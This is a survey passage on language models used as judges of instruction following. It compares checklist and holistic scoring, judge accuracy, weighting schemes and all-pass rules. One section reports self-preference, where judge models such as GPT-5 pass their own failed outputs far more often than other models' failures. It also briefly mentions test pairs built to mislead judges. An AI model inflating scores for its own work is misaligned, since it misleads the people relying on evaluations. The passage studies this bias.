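DeCE's criteria came from attorneys' answers, and Furuhashi and colleagues' checklists came from the instructions. Many other methods divide a judgement into general qualities that are the same for every task. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *REIFE*, included both kinds in a test of 15 ways to prompt a judge, with 25 open models and four sets of response pairs that people had compared. These are the average accuracies for the most relevant prompts:

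| What the judge does | LLMBar, natural | LLMBar, adversarial | MTBench | InstruSum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the better response | 74.7% | 53.5% | 70.7% | 66.0% | 66.2% |
| First writes questions for this instruction | 75.8% | 56.2% | 70.7% | 65.7% | 67.1% |
| First writes questions and its own reference answer | 76.6% | 58.3% | 70.0% | 65.6% | 67.6% |
| Consults a reference answer by GPT-4o | 76.7% | 58.0% | 70.1% | 66.0% | 67.7% |
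| Compares general qualities in separate calls | 77.1% | 42.3% | 72.5% | 62.3% | 63.6% |
| Compares general qualities in one call | 69.6% | 40.8% | 70.5% | 62.4% | 60.8% |

MTBench consists of general conversations, and InstruSum of summaries that must meet a particular request. The adversarial part of LLMBar contains pairs designed to mislead AI judges. When judges compared general qualities, such as accuracy, diversity, fluency and safety, their rate of correct choices on these pairs fell below the 50% that guessing would give.

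An example from *REIFE* suggests why. The task is to find the most common word in a sentence. One response lists "from", "a" and "perspective", which each appear twice. The other answers in a complete sentence but wrongly says that "humans" is the most common word and appears twice. The wrong answer reads better, so a judge that considers fluency separately has an extra reason to choose it. A question specific to the instruction, such as whether the response gives the most common word, directs the judge to the mistake.

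When the judge wrote such questions first, average accuracy rose by only 0.9 points over the plain prompt, and nearly all of the gain came from LLMBar. A reference answer from GPT-4o helped slightly more, without any list of questions. Since the judge still chose a winner in one step after writing its questions, the gain comes from having a list, not from separate verdicts. Separate calls may also help, since they improved accuracy by 2.8 points between the two prompts based on general qualities, but they couldn't make up for criteria that didn't fit the task.

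Weaker judges tended to gain more from elaborate prompts. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of −0.455 between a model's accuracy with the plain prompt and its improvement with its best alternative prompt. With that alternative, Mistral-7B improved by an average of 9.4 points across the four datasets, and Llama-3.1-405B by 3.2. Picking the best of 14 alternatives after seeing the results exaggerates both gains, but the difference between them suggests that today's much stronger judges may benefit less from elaborate prompts.

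Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Evaluating the Evaluator* when they varied how much information they gave an AI judge about the criterion. People had scored texts from eight datasets on 34 criteria, such as coherence, surprise and factuality. The AI judges predicted these scores using one of three prompts. The first asked only about quality, the second named the criterion, and the third also defined it and described what each score meant.

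GPT-4-Turbo's average correlation with the human scores was 0.414 with the generic prompt, 0.468 with the criterion's name and 0.469 with the full description, so the description added almost nothing beyond the name. The smaller Llama 3 8B rose from 0.256 with the generic prompt to 0.294 with the name and 0.352 with the description, a larger gain from the description than from the name. Phi-3-Medium's correlation was lower with the full description than with the name alone.

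Detailed descriptions helped most with unusual criteria. On one set of stories, the average correlation across judges was 0.193 with the generic prompt, 0.273 with the criterion's name and 0.340 with its detailed description. On InstruSum, whose summaries had to follow specific instructions, the average stayed between 0.13 and 0.16 with all three prompts. Murugadoss and colleagues tested longer explanations of a criterion but didn't split any criterion into smaller questions. Their results suggest that a strong judge doesn't need a long definition of "respectful tone", but they don't show whether it would overlook the tone when an instruction has seven other requirements.

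When marking essays, an AI judge can match human raters better on overall scores than on separate ones. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) compared five open models with human markers on three collections of essays. It measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. The best model, Llama-3.1-70B, reached 0.60 on the collection where each essay had one overall score. On the two collections with separate scores for traits such as organization, vocabulary and grammar, its best results were 0.41 and 0.32.

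The three collections had different writers, markers and scales, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of scoring traits separately. Some of it comes from the models marking too strictly. On the collection with the lowest agreement, which had six traits, Llama-3.1-70B scored essays 0.66 points too low on average, while its overall scores in the first collection were 0.05 points too low. The models were especially harsh on traits such as grammar. Kucia and colleagues recommend measuring this harshness on a small set of human-marked essays and correcting for it, which should raise agreement without changing how the model ranks the essays.

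The full marking guide raised Llama-3.1-70B's agreement on overall scores from 0.53 to 0.60 but lowered its agreement on the six traits from 0.32 to 0.24. These traits are broad qualities scored on a five-point scale, so a yes/no question about whether a summary has two sentences should be easier to judge. But checklist questions about whether the writing is "clear" or "engaging" may be hard to judge for the same reason the traits are.

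### How the human target and the task affect the result

A comparison with human raters favours whichever AI judge scores responses the way those people did, either as a whole or by requirement. In the earlier example of two sets of hotel reviews, a reader could reasonably prefer response A although response B met one more requirement. If people give overall ratings and prefer A, a judge that answers all eight questions correctly will still disagree with them. If the judge is instead compared with the experts' count of requirements met, a holistic judge that sensibly prefers A will be marked wrong.

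The INFOBENCH results are hard to combine because the studies compared AI judges with different expert judgements. Qin and colleagues compared GPT-4's checklist answers with the experts' answers, while Furuhashi and colleagues compared AI judges' overall ratings with the experts' overall ratings. The experts provided both kinds of judgement for the same 250 responses, so researchers could test one AI judge with both methods against both kinds of expert judgement. This would show how much of any advantage comes from scoring responses the same way the experts did.

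The evidence for decomposed scoring is strongest for instructions with several explicit conditions, especially when some conditions depend on others or a program can check them. On ComplexBench, decomposed scoring matched human raters better than whole-response scoring did, even though the raters were judging which response they preferred overall. For specialist questions like those in DeCE, the advantage seems to depend on the checklist containing what an expert considers essential.

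General conversation is different, because people also care about qualities that the user never requested. With GPT-4o as the judge, the detailed prompt from WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, scored 84.0% on MTBench, compared with 79.8% for Liu and colleagues' plain prompt. On InstruSum, where the summary had to meet a specific request, the detailed prompt scored 73.7%, compared with 81.3% for the plain prompt. A prompt that works well for judging chat can therefore be a poor choice for judging instruction following.

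## How often is the verdict on a single requirement right?

Requirements that a program can check conclusively give the cleanest measure of an AI judge's accuracy. Human ratings can't fully show how often a verdict is right, because people disagree about many requirements and make mistakes about others.

### Requirements that a program can check

IFEval is a benchmark of 541 prompts whose requirements a short program can check. Pombal and colleagues had 12 models respond to the prompts, then had the same 12 models judge all the responses, one requirement at a time. Each judge gave 10,008 verdicts, one for each requirement on each response. The judges' verdicts matched the program's 81% to 91% of the time.

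Those figures are less impressive than they look. The responses met about 90% of the requirements, so a judge that always answered YES would have been right about 90% of the time. Only two of the 12 judges, GPT-5 and GPT-oss-120B, did better than that. It is more informative to ask how often a judge passed a requirement that the response had failed:

| Judge | Accuracy on all items | Failures by unrelated models that it passed | Its own failures that it passed | Balanced accuracy (approximate) |
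|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 89% | 95.8% | 98.6% | 51% |
| Qwen3 235B | 89% | 61.7% | 80.0% | 65% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 81% | 39.8% | 45.8% | 72% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 84% | 36.6% | 35.9% | 75% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 91% | 18.5% | 24.1% | 86% |
| GPT-5 | 91% | 14.9% | 21.9% | 88% |

The balanced accuracies are rough calculations from the paper's counts. Gemma 3 4B and GPT-5 are two points apart in plain accuracy, but Gemma marked nearly every requirement as met, while GPT-5 caught about 85% of the failures.

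Their mistakes also push the overall score in opposite directions. The responses met 90% of the requirements, but the figure would be about 99% by Gemma's verdicts and about 84% by GPT-5's. Roughly 750 times, GPT-5 rejected a requirement that the program counted as met, nearly five times as often as it passed a failed one. Some of those rejections may not be mistakes, since a program and a careful reader can disagree about where a sentence ends.

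Under the formula that Collot and colleagues use, a true gap of 10 points between two models would show up as about 8 points with GPT-5 as the judge and about 0.2 points with Gemma. Even GPT-5 is unreliable for measuring an all-pass rate. If its errors were independent, a judge with 91% accuracy would get all eight verdicts on the hotel reviews right only 47% of the time.

Some judges do better when they reason before answering. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 84% at its default setting to 92% with even low reasoning effort. GPT-5 stayed between 90% and 92% at every level.

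### Requirements on which judges disagree

Most instructions also set requirements that no program can check. Pan and colleagues built RubricEval to test judges on these, using 20,685 requirements from six instruction-following benchmarks, including INFOBENCH, ComplexBench and CFBench. People had written or checked all of the requirements. Nine open models wrote the responses, so the failures are ones that models really make. Since labelling everything by hand would have taken too long, Pan and colleagues used AI judges to produce the labels in three steps:

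1. Four judges checked each response against its whole checklist at once: DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1. Pan and colleagues discarded every item on which all four agreed.
2. The same four judges checked the remaining items individually and explained their verdicts. If they now agreed, the item went into the easy set with their verdict as its label. The easy set has 2,034 items.
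3. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the four explanations for each item still in dispute and gave their own verdicts. If the two agreed, the item went into the hard set, which has 1,452 items. If they didn't, Pan and colleagues discarded it.

This left 3,486 items. The judges' balanced accuracy fell sharply from the easy set to the hard one:

| Judge | Easy set | Hard set | Part in making the labels |
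|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not tested | 55.7% | One of the four judges |
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 56.0% | None |
| GPT-4.1 | not tested | 63.1% | One of the four judges |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9% | 63.9% | None |
| GPT-5.1 | not tested | 72.3% | None |
| DeepSeek-R1 | not tested | 73.6% | Settled the hard items |
| GPT-oss-120B | 89.6% | 75.9% | None |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not tested | 83.0% | None |
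| o3 | not tested | 84.8% | Settled the hard items |

Small judges scored low even on the easy set, where Qwen2.5-7B got 65% and Llama-3.1-8B got 64%. GPT-4o, which many instruction-following benchmarks have used as their judge, did little better than guessing on the hard set.

However, the hard-set scores are a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary requirements, because Pan and colleagues kept only 17% of the items they started with, and most of those they discarded were probably easy to judge. In a separate test on 506 items with human labels, the four judges were right 96.6% of the time when they all agreed. When they disagreed, a majority vote was right only 69.5% of the time, while o3 alone was right 79.9% of the time. An evaluator could therefore run several judges and send only the disputed items to a person.

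The way Pan and colleagues chose the items also affects the ranking. Every hard item split the four original judges, so between one and three of them matched its label, and their average accuracy in that round could be at most 75%. This partly explains the low scores of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1 when they judged the items again, but not GPT-4o's, because it wasn't one of the four. GPT-5.1 had no part in the labelling either, so its 72% is a fairer guide to how a strong judge handles disputed requirements.

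The selection had the opposite effect on o3. An item entered the hard set only if o3 and DeepSeek-R1 gave the same verdict, so every label in the set matches o3's earlier verdict. o3's score of 85% therefore measures how often it repeated that verdict without being shown the other judges' explanations. DeepSeek-R1's earlier verdicts also match every label, but it scored only 74%.

The labels match human verdicts only 85% of the time, so a judge that always agreed with people would also have scored about 85%. Differences between judges near the top of the table may therefore reflect errors in the labels. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) avoids this problem with a benchmark of 2,458 human-labelled items, though these come from research and coding tasks rather than general instructions.

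### Which types of requirement are hardest to judge?

Pan and colleagues sorted the requirements into 13 types and measured the plain accuracy of four judges on each. The table runs from the type with the highest average accuracy to the one with the lowest:

| Type of requirement | GPT-4o | Qwen3-235B | o3-mini | GPT-oss-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency with earlier turns | 75.6% | 91.0% | 74.2% | 89.0% |
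| Order of elements | 61.3% | 80.0% | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Style and tone | 79.0% | 79.4% | 79.0% | 87.0% |
| Content to leave out | 71.4% | 80.4% | 83.9% | 87.8% |
| Limits on quantity or length | 68.7% | 78.6% | 88.6% | 86.6% |
| Language and grammar | 70.2% | 75.8% | 83.9% | 89.4% |
| Content to include | 72.3% | 77.1% | 80.6% | 86.8% |
| Conditions ("if X, do Y") | 71.8% | 78.0% | 80.9% | 84.8% |
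| Format and structure | 66.8% | 75.9% | 84.9% | 86.1% |
| Staying on a topic | 72.9% | 72.9% | 78.4% | 83.5% |
| Quality, such as clear sentences | 72.5% | 74.8% | 75.2% | 83.2% |
| Role or persona | 72.0% | 71.1% | 77.6% | 81.6% |
| Completing a set task | 66.3% | 73.5% | 72.4% | 86.6% |
| All types | 71.2% | 77.5% | 81.4% | 86.2% |

The choice of judge affects accuracy more than the type of requirement does. GPT-4o and GPT-oss-120B are 15 points apart overall, while the best and worst requirement types differ by about 8 points when averaged over the four judges.

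The judges also have different weaknesses. GPT-4o was better at judging whether a text had the right tone than whether a list was in the right order, even though order is a matter of fact. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and GPT-oss-120B, did well on order and quantity, probably because they work through the elements one by one before answering. They had more trouble with general quality and roles. For example, one requirement in the benchmark is that the response fit the persona of a painfully shy 11-year-old girl, which a judge can't check by counting.

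Pan and colleagues suggest checking format with programs instead of a language model, as Wen and colleagues did for ComplexBench. But the table leaves out every requirement on which four judges agreed at once, including any length limits or formatting rules that were obvious to all of them, so it isn't a general ranking of difficulty.

### One requirement at a time or the whole checklist at once

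Pan and colleagues also compared one-at-a-time and all-at-once checking on a sample of RubricEval, with GPT-4.1 and the smaller Qwen2.5-32B as judges. These are the balanced accuracies when the judges explained their reasoning before each verdict:

| Items | GPT-4.1, one at a time | GPT-4.1, all at once | Qwen2.5-32B, one at a time | Qwen2.5-32B, all at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sample | 82.2% | 70.4% | 77.4% | 69.9% |
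| Easy set | 95.7% | 79.8% | 88.0% | 77.2% |
| Hard set | 63.2% | 59.0% | 62.8% | 57.6% |

Checking requirements one at a time, in separate calls, was more accurate than checking them together, by 12 points with GPT-4.1 as the judge and by 7 with Qwen. Having the judge explain its verdict added 7 to 9 points for both judges under either method, about as much as separate calls added for Qwen.

But the way Pan and colleagues built the benchmark favors one-at-a-time checking. They kept an item only if the four original judges disagreed about it when they saw the whole checklist, so at least one all-at-once verdict on every item was wrong. They put an item in the easy set only if all four judges agreed when they checked it on its own, and they used that shared verdict as the label. On the easy set, the judges' one-at-a-time verdicts were therefore 100% correct by definition, while their all-at-once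 verdicts could average at most 75%. GPT-4.1 was one of those judges, and its 16-point gap on the easy set largely reflects this selection.

Qwen2.5-32B took no part in the labelling, so its results are more useful, though items that confuse four judges in a long list will probably confuse a fifth. The hard set is a fairer test because the four judges disagreed on its items under both methods, and the advantage shrinks to 4 or 5 points there. Pan and colleagues write that the pattern holds for every type of instruction, but their figures for the hard set include exceptions. For instructions from a system prompt, which sets rules for a whole conversation, all-at-once checking was more accurate for both judges.

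A later study, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), found almost no difference between the two methods on datasets that were not built from disagreements between AI judges. On RiceChem, a set of students' chemistry answers, seeing the whole checklist changed the three judges' accuracy by at most 2.2 points, and that largest change was an improvement. On HealthBench, one judge was right 70.4% of the time with separate criteria and 70.9% with all of them together. All these differences were small enough to be chance. Separate calls may still help with disputed requirements or weaker judges, but most evaluators would gain less than RubricEval's 7 to 12 points.

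Checking each requirement in a separate call and explaining each verdict also brought different judges' overall scores closer together. Pan and colleagues had GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and GPT-5.1 score Qwen2.5-7B's responses to CFBench. When the judges checked all of a response's requirements at once without explaining their verdicts, GPT-4o's average score was 80% and GPT-5.1's was 55%, a gap of 25 points. When they checked one requirement at a time and explained each verdict, the average scores ranged from 62% to 74%, a gap of 12 points.

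A narrower gap makes scores from different judges easier to compare, but it doesn't make them right. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), after an AI model rewrote scoring guidelines to make them clearer, five judges agreed more often with one another but no more often with people.

### Judges that pass their own failures

Many evaluators use a judge that is also one of the models under test, or a close relative of one. Self-preference is the tendency of a judge to favour its own responses when they don't deserve it. To measure it for single requirements, Pombal and colleagues took the share of its own failures that a judge passed and divided it by the share it passed for unrelated models:

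$$\text{self-preference ratio} = \frac{\text{share of its own failures passed}}{\text{average share of unrelated models' failures passed}}$$

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The division matters because a lenient judge passes many of its own failures without favouring itself. Gemma 3 4B passed 98.6% of its own failures on IFEval, but its ratio is only 1.03 because it also passed nearly all of the other models' failures.

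On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1. GPT-5 had the highest, 1.47, but this estimate is imprecise because it rests on only 32 requirements that GPT-5 failed, seven of which it passed as a judge. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.48 to 2.53. Qwen3 235B's ratio of 1.30 is more precise, with an interval of 1.11 to 1.48.

The effect was far stronger on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark where each requirement is a test that the program must pass. GPT-5 marked 38% of its own failures as passes, compared with less than 2% of unrelated models' failures, a ratio of about 20. The ratio was about 6 for GPT-oss-120B and slightly below 1 for Qwen3 235B.

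GPT-5 might pass more of its own failures because a strong model makes subtler mistakes, which any judge would find harder to spot. To test this, Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with other capable models on tests that both had failed. GPT-5 was still 5 to 12 times as likely to pass its own failure. This doesn't prove that it was favouring its own work. A model that misreads a coding problem when writing a solution may well misread it the same way when judging that solution, and so accept the wrong program. Whatever the cause, the model's score comes out too high.

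Pombal and colleagues tested the nine open models with four judging methods: checking requirements one at a time, checking them all at once, directly estimating the share of requirements met, and choosing between two responses. On IFEval, self-preference was much stronger when judges chose between two responses than with any other method. Checklists had no clear advantage over a direct estimate, which suggests that self-preference falls because each response is judged by itself, not because the requirements are split up. Checking requirements one at a time produced slightly more self-preference than checking them all at once. Pombal and colleagues suggest that a narrow question makes it easier for a judge to explain away a failure.

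Judges that checked requirements one at a time ranked two models' responses in the same order as the program, counting ties, between 75% (Claude 4.5 Haiku) and 86% (GPT-5) of the time. When a judge overrated a response that should have lost, it declared a tie in at least 88% of cases rather than picking the wrong winner. The usual mistake was missing a failed requirement.

More reasoning did not reduce self-preference. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's ratio was 0.98 at its default setting and about 1.6 with reasoning, even though its accuracy improved. The ratio can rise this way when a judge improves more at catching other models' failures than at catching its own.

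A majority vote of five judges from different developers reduced the bias, especially on LiveCodeBench, where it cut the ratio for GPT-5's responses from about 20 to about 4. On IFEval, the reductions were too small to distinguish from chance. A vote can't remove the bias completely because different judges sometimes pass the same failed requirement.

Self-preference is harder to measure when no program can supply the right answers. On HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues used a majority vote of five judges as the standard. After they allowed for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 gave itself almost 5 points too many out of 100, and Gemma 3 4B gave itself nearly 11. The Llama 4 and Claude 4.5 judges were, if anything, stricter about their own failures than about other models'. A 5-point bonus can change the order of the leading models on a benchmark, and could do more damage in training if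 a model learns from a judge that misses the mistakes they share.

### Judges that are stricter than experts

On IFEval, most judges' worst error was passing requirements that responses had failed. In a study of research plans, judges instead failed requirements that the plans had met. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, tested AI-written plans for 100 research goals. For each goal, a language model had written ten requirements based on a published paper. Three machine-learning experts judged each plan against these requirements, and then GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet did the same.

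The AI judges agreed with the majority of the experts on only 39% to 59% of the requirements. They agreed 89% to 98% of the time when the experts decided that a plan failed a requirement, but only 22% to 49% of the time when the experts decided that it met one. Because the experts marked about three-quarters of the requirements as met, a judge that always answered YES would have agreed with them more often than any of the AI judges did. The AI judges' balanced accuracy was still between 60% and 70%, which is better than chance.

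Much of this gap probably comes from different standards. Goel and colleagues found that the experts usually counted a requirement as met if the plan addressed it, even imperfectly. The AI judges had to count it as unmet if the relevant part of the plan broke any of seven general guidelines, including ones that called for specific detail, good justification and reasonable cost. For example, one checklist for a system that rewrites software documentation required a rule for deciding when to stop making changes. If a plan promised such a rule without describing it, an expert could reasonably answer YES, but an AI judge following the guidelines would have to answer NO.

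The AI judges' agreement with one another supports this explanation. Their kappas were between 0.57 and 0.63 on whether a plan covered everything in a requirement, one of the seven guidelines, but only between 0.37 and 0.42 on whether the requirement was met under all seven. To show how many of the strict verdicts were wrong, Goel and colleagues would need to give experts and judges the same rule for partial answers.

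## What can a list of requirements miss or weigh wrongly?

A checklist score can mislead even when every answer behind it is defensible. Suppose a model receives INFOBENCH's hotel-review instruction but writes ten restaurant reviews. Five are positive and five negative, each is one sentence beginning with "CUSTOMER" and a number, and a good two-sentence summary follows. Question 1, which asks whether the text includes hotel reviews, gets a NO. A judge that takes the other seven questions to be about format can answer YES to all of them, so the response scores 7/8.

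A second judge might decide that questions 2 to 6 and question 8 are also about hotel reviews, and answer NO to each because there are none. Qin and colleagues' rule that missing information means NO supports this reading. Only question 7, on whether the summary has two sentences, still gets a YES, so the score falls to 1/8. A very literal judge would give 5/8, because only the first three questions mention "hotel reviews" in their full wording.

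A response with ten good hotel reviews, one of which has a second sentence, also scores 7/8. Someone could fix that response in a few seconds, while the restaurant reviews are useless to someone who wanted hotel reviews. The all-pass rate doesn't distinguish the two responses either, since both fail.

### When one requirement depends on another

Wen and colleagues built such dependencies into the scoring of ComplexBench. A question counts as met only if the judge answers YES to it and to every question it depends on:

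$$r'_q = r_q \wedge \bigwedge_{p \in \text{Dep}(q)} r_p$$

Here $r_q$ is the judge's verdict on question $q$, and $\text{Dep}(q)$ is the set of questions that $q$ depends on, such as those about an earlier task or choosing the right branch of a condition. Requirements that apply side by side don't affect one another.

If annotators treated the hotel reviews and their summary as two tasks in order, the restaurant response would score 4/8, because the NO to question 1 would also fail the three questions about the summary. But the response with one overlong review would also score 4/8, since question 3 belongs to the first task too. The rule fails the later task after any mistake in the first, whether or not that mistake ruins the later work. Even so, it brought GPT-4's scores closer to human preferences in the comparison described earlier.

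When an instruction has conditions, a model can also follow the right branch by luck. To detect this, Wen and colleagues grouped instructions that were identical except for the condition, such as one about the *Mona Lisa* and one about a painting of a horse, and gave credit only if a model met every requirement in the whole group. GPT-4 did so for only 14.9% of the groups whose instructions had conditions within conditions.

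### Which requirements matter most

Another approach is to give important requirements more weight. In *TOWER*, Ziems, Zhang and Jiang (2024) had GPT-4-Turbo arrange each INFOBENCH checklist as a tree, with the most basic question at the top and questions that elaborate on it below. For example, "Is the generated text a letter?" would sit above a question about whether the letter is warm and supportive. A question's weight is 1 divided by its level, so the top question has a weight of 1, questions on the second level 1/2, and those on the third 1/3.

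Four students who didn't know the project ranked the questions within individual instructions by importance. Ziems and colleagues then measured the Spearman correlation between these rankings and several automatic methods:

| Source of the weights | Average correlation with the students |
|---|---|
| The other students | 0.74 |
| Level in the tree | 0.72 |
| GPT-4-Turbo scores each question's importance from 1 to 5 | 0.28 |
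| GPT-4-Turbo ranks the questions | 0.13 |
| Equal weights | −0.02 |

The tree matched the students almost as well as they matched one another. The result for equal weights means little, because equal weights don't put the questions in any order. Spearman's correlation depends only on order, so the experiment supports the order of the questions but not the size of the weights. Weights of 1, 0.9 and 0.8 would have done exactly as well as 1, 1/2 and 1/3.

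For the hotel reviews, a tree might have question 1 at the top, questions 2 to 6 on the second level and the two remaining questions about the summary on the third. The weights then add up to 4.17. The restaurant response loses 1 and scores 0.76, while the response with one overlong review loses 1/2 and scores 0.88. The order is right, but 0.76 is still high for a response on the wrong subject.

The tree also can't show that one requirement matters more than another on the same level. In the earlier comparison, response A had a two-sentence review and a three-sentence summary, and response B had ten glowing reviews instead of five. The tree gives the balance of praise and complaint the same weight as the word "CUSTOMER", so B still scores higher, 0.88 to 0.80, even though a user who needed the negative reviews would prefer A.

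Tree weights changed the ranking of models. Llama-3-70B fell from second place to fourth, and GPT-3.5-Turbo rose from fifth to third. To see which score people preferred, Ziems and colleagues picked the responses on which TOWER and DRFR differed most. People agreed with TOWER 68% of the time, though the paper doesn't report how many cases they judged.

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, show how minor items on a checklist can outweigh an essential one. In their example, a user asks for the capital of France. One response correctly answers Paris, while another answers incorrectly but has a heading and a friendly closing. If the checklist has one equally weighted question for each of these three features, the wrong answer scores 2/3 and the correct one scores 1/3. Overlapping questions can also distort the score, because a response can earn several points for a single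 recommendation.

The ICW method prompts a language model to pick the more important of two criteria, for every pair and in both orders. It then searches for weights whose ratios fit the answers. If the model ranks the correct capital above either the heading or the closing, and ICW sets the ratio at 3, the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. A response with only the correct capital then beats one with only the heading and the closing by 0.6 to 0.4. Sometimes no set of weights can fit, for instance when the model picks the first criterion over the second, the second over the third and the third over the first. If the answers are too inconsistent, ICW repeats all the comparisons.

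Yang and colleagues tested this on response pairs with a known preferred response, keeping the checklists and verdicts the same and changing only the weights. On Precise-IF, a set of pairs about following exact instructions, accuracy was 72.0% with equal weights, 72.3% when GPT-4.1 assigned all the weights at once, and 76.2% with ICW. On five other benchmarks, the gains over equal weights were 1 to 3 points. Much of the improvement may come from steadier weights, since averaging several sets of directly assigned weights reached 75.6% on Precise-IF. Yang and colleagues also chose ICW's settings separately for each benchmark, which may have favoured it.

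Better weights can't correct wrong answers to the checklist questions. When GPT-4.1-mini answered them, ICW raised accuracy on Precise-IF only from 64.7% to 65.5%. ICW also requires many comparisons when the list is long. The eight hotel-review questions would need 56, although an evaluator can reuse the weights for every response to the same instruction.

A simpler safeguard is to fix the total weight of each category of requirement in advance. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark for financial spreadsheets, does this for its 129 criteria. Adding more formatting checks reduces the weight of each one but leaves the category's total unchanged. Individual weights range from 0.08% for the right file extension to 10.36% for the accuracy of the final calculation.

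Experts' weights can be questionable too. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, examined 60 checklists that experts had written for professional and computer tasks. Of the 48 that they could score, 10 tended to give more weight to the less essential criteria. On average, a response could fail the essential criterion with the least weight and still keep 95% of the score. But a panel of five expert personas, all played by GPT-5.5, decided which criteria were essential, so these figures show disagreement between the experts and a language model, not necessarily a mistake by the experts.

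### How one question can fail a good response

Weights make no difference to an all-pass score, because every question can fail the response on its own. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested all-pass scoring on AI-written reports about security problems in simulated cloud systems. They had planted the problems, so they knew which reports were correct. A judge passed 96% of the correct reports when it used a hand-written checklist of six questions per system, but 4% when it used twelve questions written by a language model, mostly because those questions required things that the task didn't, such as advice on fixing each problem.

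If a report must get a YES on every requirement to pass, one wrong NO fails a correct report, and a longer list makes such an error more likely. In one test, allowing a single NO raised the share of correct reports that passed from 6% to 69%, with the same verdicts.

Asgari and colleagues found a similar effect with answers and summaries that people had checked for unsupported claims. Using ten general questions about faithfulness and the all-pass rule, the judge passed only 41% of the faithful responses. When it read the same ten points as a paragraph and gave one overall verdict, it passed 75%. With no criteria, it passed 81%, but it caught 88% of the unfaithful responses, compared with 95% with the checklist. Under the all-pass rule, one doubtful inference is enough to fail an otherwise good response that a holistic judge could pass.

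Asgari and colleagues used the Shapley value to find the questions responsible. This is a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Here the players are the checklist questions, and the result is that a response fails. If the questions are added to an empty checklist in random order, the first one that gets a NO fails the response, and later NOs change nothing. When $k$ questions get a NO, each has a $1/k$ chance of coming first, so each receives $1/k$ of the responsibility. This share counts as credit if the response is flawed and as blame if it is correct.

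Their example has four questions, A to D, and five responses:

| Response | True status | Questions that get a NO | Share for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flawed | A | 1 credit |
| 2 | Flawed | A and B | 1/2 credit |
| 3 | Flawed | B, C and D | 1/3 credit |
| 4 | Correct | D | 1 blame |
| 5 | Correct | None | None |

Question A must stay, because response 1 would pass without it. Removing D lets the correct response 4 pass without letting any faulty response through, since response 3 still fails B and C. Each question's share depends on the other questions on the list, so an evaluator has to recalculate the shares after each change. A question about a rare fault may also get no credit only because no labelled response has that fault.

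When language models revised the checklists without seeing any labels, they often removed the wrong questions. Of the 186 questions they deleted, 78 were each the only question that caught a particular flawed report, and only two had contributed to failing a correct one. All the judges and revisers were Claude models, so models from other families might make different mistakes.

### Listing what a response contains or what it should contain

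The faults a judge can find also depend on what it splits up. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) compared four ways to judge an answer against a reference answer. In each, the judge decided in a single call whether the reference supported the answer fully, partially or not at all. An answer that left out part of the reference counted as partially supported.

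The first method split the candidate answer into claims and checked each against the reference. In the second, holistic method, the judge considered correctness, completeness and unsupported details, and was told not to list claims. The third split the reference into claims and checked whether the candidate answer covered each one. The fourth split both the answer and the reference. Zhang gave every method the same inputs and equally detailed instructions, but didn't limit how much the judges wrote.

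Each of three datasets supplied 200 questions with two candidate answers apiece. One candidate was always an exact copy of the reference. On ASQA, whose questions can have several meanings, and QAMPARI, whose questions have many answers, the other candidate contained only the first half of the benchmark's list of answers. On TruthfulQA it was a false answer, usually a common misconception. These are the shares of correct labels:

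| Dataset and judge | Splits the candidate | Holistic | Splits the reference | Splits both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA, Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 85.0% | 97.5% | 90.0% |
| ASQA, GPT-4.1 | 56.5% | 72.0% | 93.3% | 80.3% |
| ASQA, Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0% | 69.8% | 86.8% | 75.5% |
| ASQA, Sonnet 4.6 | 71.5% | 81.0% | not tested | not tested |
| QAMPARI, Opus 4.6 | 97.5% | 99.3% | 99.5% | 98.3% |
| QAMPARI, GPT-4.1 | 92.8% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 98.8% |
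| QAMPARI, Gemini Flash Lite | 95.3% | 99.3% | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| QAMPARI, Sonnet 4.6 | 96.3% | 99.5% | not tested | not tested |
| TruthfulQA, Opus 4.6 | 97.5% | 97.0% | 98.5% | 98.0% |
| TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 96.8% | 97.3% | 98.0% |
| TruthfulQA, Gemini Flash Lite | 96.3% | 93.0% | 95.5% | 96.8% |
| TruthfulQA, Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5% | 94.5% | not tested | not tested |

On ASQA, splitting the candidate answer into claims was 7 to 16 points less accurate than holistic judging. An incomplete answer can consist entirely of true claims, and a list of those claims doesn't show what is missing. With splitting, GPT-4.1 recognized only 16% of the incomplete answers, so its accuracy was barely better than the 50% it would have got by calling every answer fully supported. The holistic prompt mentioned completeness and the main splitting prompt didn't, but in a smaller test, splitting was still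 less accurate even with a prompt that mentioned it.

On ASQA, splitting the reference was 12 to 21 points more accurate than holistic judging but used 28–29% more tokens (the units of text that models read and write). On QAMPARI, the two were about equally accurate, but splitting the reference used 63–69% more tokens. Splitting both the reference and the candidate was more accurate than holistic judging on ASQA but less accurate than splitting only the reference, and it used more tokens than either.

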